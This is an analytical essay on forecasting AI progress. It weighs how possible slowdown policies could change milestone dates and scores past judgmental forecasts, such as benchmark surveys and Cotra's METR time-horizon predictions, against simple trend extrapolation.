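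When a law takes effect could matter as much as what it requires. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it on the first day of 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, too late to delay anything in 2027.

People asking for a slowdown disagree about how much to slow down. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", while Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. OpenAI says it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. So a forecaster has to consider everything from no new rules to a halt lasting years.

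### The record of policy forecasts

Hardly anybody has scored forecasts of AI regulation, and most are too vague to score. In August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) claimed that Washington was getting closer every day to passing a federal AI framework. Four months later no framework was law, but the commentary had given no date or probability, so it wasn't strictly wrong.

*AI 2027* was more specific. In its scenario, the Chinese government had merged Chinese companies' AI projects and made acquiring compute a priority by mid-2026. When its writers checked in August, they found no sign that this had happened. The scenario did better on technology. It had put Chinese models about six months behind, which the writers judged basically right.

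A law's timetable is also a kind of forecast. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set August 2026 and August 2027 as the starting dates for its duties for high-risk AI systems. An amendment postponed those dates by 16 and 12 months respectively, and it came into force six days before the first deadline.

In both cases governments acted later than expected, or not at all. Two cases are far too few to estimate how well such guesses correlate with outcomes, so a forecaster has no good reason to add a guess to a forecast without discounting it. Forecasts that anyone could check, such as "a 20% chance that American law requires a wait of at least 30 days by the end of 2027", would provide better evidence.

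### From a conditional date to a prediction

To turn forecasts that each assume a policy into one overall forecast, a forecaster multiplies the probability of each possible policy by the chance of reaching the milestone under it, then adds up the results.

Suppose a conditional forecast gives a milestone a 25% chance by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. A policy that delays everything by a year would lower the 2028 figure to 25%, and a two-month delay would lower it to about 46%. The table uses the delays estimated above for the waiting period and the compute cap. The weights are invented, with one set for a forecaster who thinks a slowdown is unlikely and another for one who half expects it.

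| Policy from early 2027 | Delay | Chance by end of 2028 | Weight if slowdown seems unlikely | Weight if slowdown seems likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding slowdown | None | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | 2 months | 46% | 25% | 30% |
| Cap on compute for capabilities | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Halt lasting many years | Past 2028 | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Weighted chance by end of 2028 | | | 44% | 35% |

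The waiting period has little effect here, because even a forecaster who was certain of it would only lower the forecast from 50% to 46%. In the first set of weights, the cap and the halt have a combined probability of 15% but account for five of the six points of correction. Forecasters therefore gain more from estimating the odds of severe measures than from estimating the exact length of a wait.

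The table also leaves out the probable link between policy and progress. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said his first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. Suppose the only possible policy is a long halt, with a 30% chance overall. If the halt is unrelated to progress, the chance of the milestone by the end of 2028 is 35%. If instead the halt has a 50% chance when AI is on course to reach the milestone by then, and a 10% chance when it isn't, the overall chance of a halt is still 30%, but the chance of the milestone falls to 25%.

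The relationship could also be the reverse. A government that thinks it is winning a race may be least willing to stop when progress is fastest, as Trump's remark about China suggests. If the 50% and the 10% are swapped, the chance of the milestone is 45%.

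## Adjusting a forecast by judgment

The policy weights in the last table were guesses, and forecasters handle most other factors the same way. They look at a trend, think about breakthroughs, chips and politics together, and adjust the forecast by feel. Even the AI Futures Project, which uses 33 parameters, adjusts the result by hand. Since 2021, enough people have published judgments with dates and numbers to allow some comparison with a plain trend line.

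### Predicting scores on new benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks as of the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the forecasters gave full probability distributions. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to graduate level.

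The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters were too optimistic about a third benchmark, which tests whether image recognition still works after deliberate tampering.

A trend line could not have fixed the MATH forecast, because the benchmark was new and had hardly any past scores. The history of other new benchmarks would have been a better guide. Scores on LAMBADA, for example, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. The forecasters were also unlucky with the date, since the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed.

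A year later there were two scores to extrapolate from, 6.9% and 50.3%. An S-curve through them gives about 93% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. That was slightly below the median of the forecast Steinhardt had published in July 2022, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Judgment clearly beat extrapolation here, though two points are a very poor basis for a trend.

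The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put similar questions to superforecasters and AI experts. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above a score that Google had just published and they had apparently missed. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A good general record at forecasting evidently didn't make up for knowing less about the field.

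In late 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts who answer new questions at regular intervals. Many of those questions run to 2027, 2030 or later, so they have no outcomes yet. Because the same people keep answering, the results should eventually show whose adjustments deserve weight.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey run by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would be a year later. According to Epoch AI, most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts. Brackets show the new score where OpenAI's o3 model raised a score during the survey period.

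| Question | When asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
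| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the forecasts missed by 10 points on average. Predicting no change from the bracketed scores, or from the original ones where there was no update, would have missed by 30 points. A fitted curve is a fairer comparison. For SWE-bench Verified, the curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted to release dates gave 87% for almost the same date. The respondents could take any factor into account, and their forecast was within a point of the curve's, which used none of those factors.

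The reasons for forecasting such a high score on SWE-bench Verified were sensible. Reasoning models suit such tasks, companies train hard for that benchmark, and scores usually rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated scores on the same benchmark by more. A comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was about 64% when the scenario appeared, so its forecast required a gain of 21 points in a few months, but the actual gain was about 11.

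The opposite happened with Cybench. Some respondents didn't extrapolate from earlier scores at all. Others reasoned that companies would be reluctant to report a high hacking score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. That incentive may well exist, but allowing for it lowered a forecast that would have been too low anyway.

The revenue forecast was about half of actual revenue, but extrapolating from the same information did no better. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold from $4.7 billion, which gives $9 to $14 billion. That starting figure was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But even threefold growth from a corrected base of about $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so the growth rate was the largest source of error.

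People who expected human-level machines before 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the next year than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their long-term views don't seem to have made their forecasts much better.

### Questions with no line to extend

Many of the factors people most want to weigh by judgment have no measured trend. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those probabilities is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to conclude much, but the forecast for chemical, biological and nuclear risks shows one instructive mistake. Respondents doubted that AI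 could help invent a truly new threat, but that rating could also rise if AI gave meaningful help to people with basic training, which is what happened.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. With half credit for partial hits, predictions about what companies would build or sell scored 75%, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% each for geopolitics and investment. The report's writers grade their own predictions. They also don't give probabilities, so nobody can check whether the predictions they were more confident in did better.

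Most of the missed predictions had the direction right but the date wrong. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It counted that as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Anyone adjusting a one-year forecast for an event like this also has to get the year right, and negotiations and deals usually take more than twelve months.

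### Cotra's time-horizon forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra published her forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had come third in the AI Digest survey, though she too had greatly underestimated revenue. METR's longest measured time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling rate from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised that to 24 because the recent pace might be faster than the long-run one. She put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at about 40.

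The February estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. On March 5 she wrote that her forecast had been much too conservative, and that it was "no longer very plausible" that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The next table compares it with both of her forecasts and with three simple extrapolations from Opus 4.5 to the end of December. The extrapolations use doubling times that METR published in January: 196 days since 2019, 165 days since 2023 on its old set of tasks, and 131 days since 2023 on its enlarged set.

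| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Miss against 27 hours, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 20 | 0.4 too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 0.2 too low |
| Trend since 2023, old tasks | 26 | 0.1 too low |
| Trend since 2023, enlarged set | 40 | 0.6 too high |
| Cotra, March | over 100 | at least 1.9 too high |

Her January adjustment helped by only about a quarter of a doubling. The window mattered more than the judgment, since the three trend lines range from 20 to 40 hours.

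The comparison has a serious weakness, because METR changed its tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, while her forecasts assumed the old kind of software task. The March forecast was the better one if the best model's horizon on the old kind of task would have been above 49 hours, which is halfway between 24 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. For that to be true, the new tasks must have lowered the reading by a factor of about 1.8, which is possible. The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler examined could shift horizons by more than that, though an error common to both sets of tasks would largely cancel out here.

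If the 27-hour estimate is about right, the March revision gave too much weight to one very uncertain measurement. Restarting the long-run trend from 12 hours would have given about 38 hours by December, and the faster trend would have given 69. Both are well above 27, so part of the error came from the starting point. Her other evidence included AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. But those jobs were unusually well specified, and she herself distinguished them from METR's tasks.

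In an informal poll late in 2025, when the record time horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes, about a dozen METR staff gave on average a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Extending the long-run trend from that record gives about 11 hours by then. The staff's judgment was much more accurate than the long-run trend, but a trend with a four-month doubling time would have matched the outcome.

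Cotra's other January forecasts covered ten concrete tasks. She gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five by December, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. When she scored them in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI had clearly managed two of the easier five, playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder five, it had arguably managed only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. But she had expected AI to manage four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so three easier tasks and one harder one by August is also roughly what a well-calibrated forecaster would see.

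### Drawing the curve by hand

Some forecasters don't use a formula. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, dynomight argues that forecasting by intuition consists of thinking hard and making up numbers, and that a mathematical forecast adds a model between those two steps. The numbers are still made up, but the mathematics makes them harder to see and dispute.

On this view, a simulation is worth building when the rules are well understood but interact in complicated ways, as with global temperature. By contrast, a model of how many countries have nuclear weapons would have to include most of world politics, so a forecaster might do better to note that the number has risen by nine in 80 years. The time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* has no separate variables for compute, money or algorithms and mostly predicts how fast one quantity will rise, so Dynomight thinks its mathematics adds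 little.

A forecaster can instead plot the data, draw many plausible curves, and count how many reach a given level by each year. Fifty such curves for the 80% time horizon reached one month at a median date of early 2032, and one in ten reached it by about September 2028. The median date for reaching ten years was 2037.

That last figure is misleading. Only 54% of the curves reach a ten-year horizon by 2050, and the published percentiles seem to cover only those curves. The 10th-percentile date for a ten-year horizon is slightly earlier than the one for a one-year horizon, which would be impossible if both percentiles included every curve. Counting all fifty curves, the median date for a ten-year horizon falls after 2045.

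Critics of forecasting with hand-drawn curves have two main complaints. The first is that people tend to spread their curves over everything that could happen. After drawing one fast future, they feel silly drawing nine more like it, even if they think the fast future is the most likely. The drawing tool tries to prevent this by showing one curve at a time. The second complaint is that the curves only convert a person's probabilities into pictures and back, losing some information each way. The blogger finds it much easier to imagine one future than to state the chance of passing a given level by a given year, but the critic who raised this complaint would have to work out the probabilities before drawing.

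If the 80% horizon starts at roughly 5 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it will reach one month in spring 2028. That is earlier than on nine-tenths of the fifty curves, and the blogger has since acknowledged giving acceleration too low a probability. At the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach one month in late 2029, well inside the curves' range.

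Drawing a curve by hand also leaves no record of the reasons for its shape. If the curve bends downwards in 2029, a later reader can't tell whether the person was thinking of power shortages or regulation, and so can't tell which belief was wrong. The method is therefore a poor way to judge individual factors, though it works well for finding out how uncertain somebody is about a single trend.

### Averaging several methods

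Since nobody knows in advance which method will do best, a forecaster can average several. Quantities that grow by multiplication need averaging on a logarithmic scale, so that 10 and 40 hours average to 20. The arithmetic guarantees that

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

In March 2026 a forecaster could have combined the long-run line (20 hours), the faster line (40) and Cotra's new judgment (taken as 100). The average squared error of these forecasts against 27 hours, measured in doublings, is 1.36. Averaging them on the same scale gives 43 hours, which has a squared error of 0.46, lower by the forecasts' variance of 0.90. The long-run line alone would have done better, at 0.19, but choosing it required knowing that the pace since February would look slower. The median, 40 hours, has a squared error of 0.32 and protects a little better than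 the average against one extreme forecast.

Averaging helps less when every method makes the same mistake. For AI revenue in 2025, threefold growth from the old base gave $14 billion, the survey gave $16 billion and threefold growth from the corrected base gave $19 billion. Their average, about $16 billion, was roughly half the actual revenue. A forecaster should combine methods that use different information, such as a trend in capability and a survey of engineers, and shouldn't count three versions of one trend as independent forecasts.

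### Limiting adjustments and recording the reasons

People tend to adjust too far when they have a vivid reason. The eight-hour scenario that Greenblatt took seriously for August 2025 was almost five times too far from the trend. Cotra's March adjustment, measured from the 20-hour trend, was also about five times too large, if METR's November figure is comparable. Both adjustments were in the right direction.

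One defence is to cap the adjustment at the largest departure from trend seen over a similar period. From March 2025 to November 2026, the time horizon rose to 1.9 doublings above the seven-month line, or about 1.1 doublings a year. Rounded to one doubling a year, this cap would have limited the March forecast to 40 hours and the August 2025 forecast to about 2.2 hours, compared with an actual 2.3. This isn't a fair test, because the cap comes from the same period as the forecasts. A cap would also have ruled out the jump on MATH in 2022, so it suits only quantities with a long and fairly steady record. It shouldn't apply to cases like Meehl's broken leg.

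The other defence is to write down each adjustment separately, with its size, its reason and a check that could show the reason was wrong. For the January forecast, an entry could read: "Trend 20 hours; raised to 24 because the recent pace may be faster than the long-run one; check the doubling time in December." The horizon doubled about every 4.8 months from Opus 4.5 to METR's November figure, compared with 6.4 months on the long-run trend. So the recent pace does seem to have been faster, though the change of tasks makes this uncertain.

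Steinhardt's 2022 forecast for MATH shows why forecasters should score their reasons as well as the total. He listed possible sources of improvement and could easily imagine them adding 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. He named most of the right sources but forgot that larger models usually train on more text. He also expected developers to train on more mathematics, but the next record-holder used 1.5 billion words and symbols of it, down from its predecessor's 26 billion. Anyone who checked only the final number would have seen a good forecast and missed both mistakes.

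A forecaster can record a chain of reasoning in the same way. In November, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Algorithms are only one part of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. She assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally to algorithms, so she squared that figure to get a four- to ninefold gain in labour. She then raised it to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about experiments, which somebody could test by checking how much research slows when a team has less compute.

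With enough entries, a forecaster can calculate the correlation between past adjustments and actual departures from trend, and shrink future adjustments accordingly. If the true correlation is 0.3, about 60 independent adjustments are needed to distinguish it clearly from zero. A forecaster who makes five a quarter would need three years, and a group that pools its records could do it in one.
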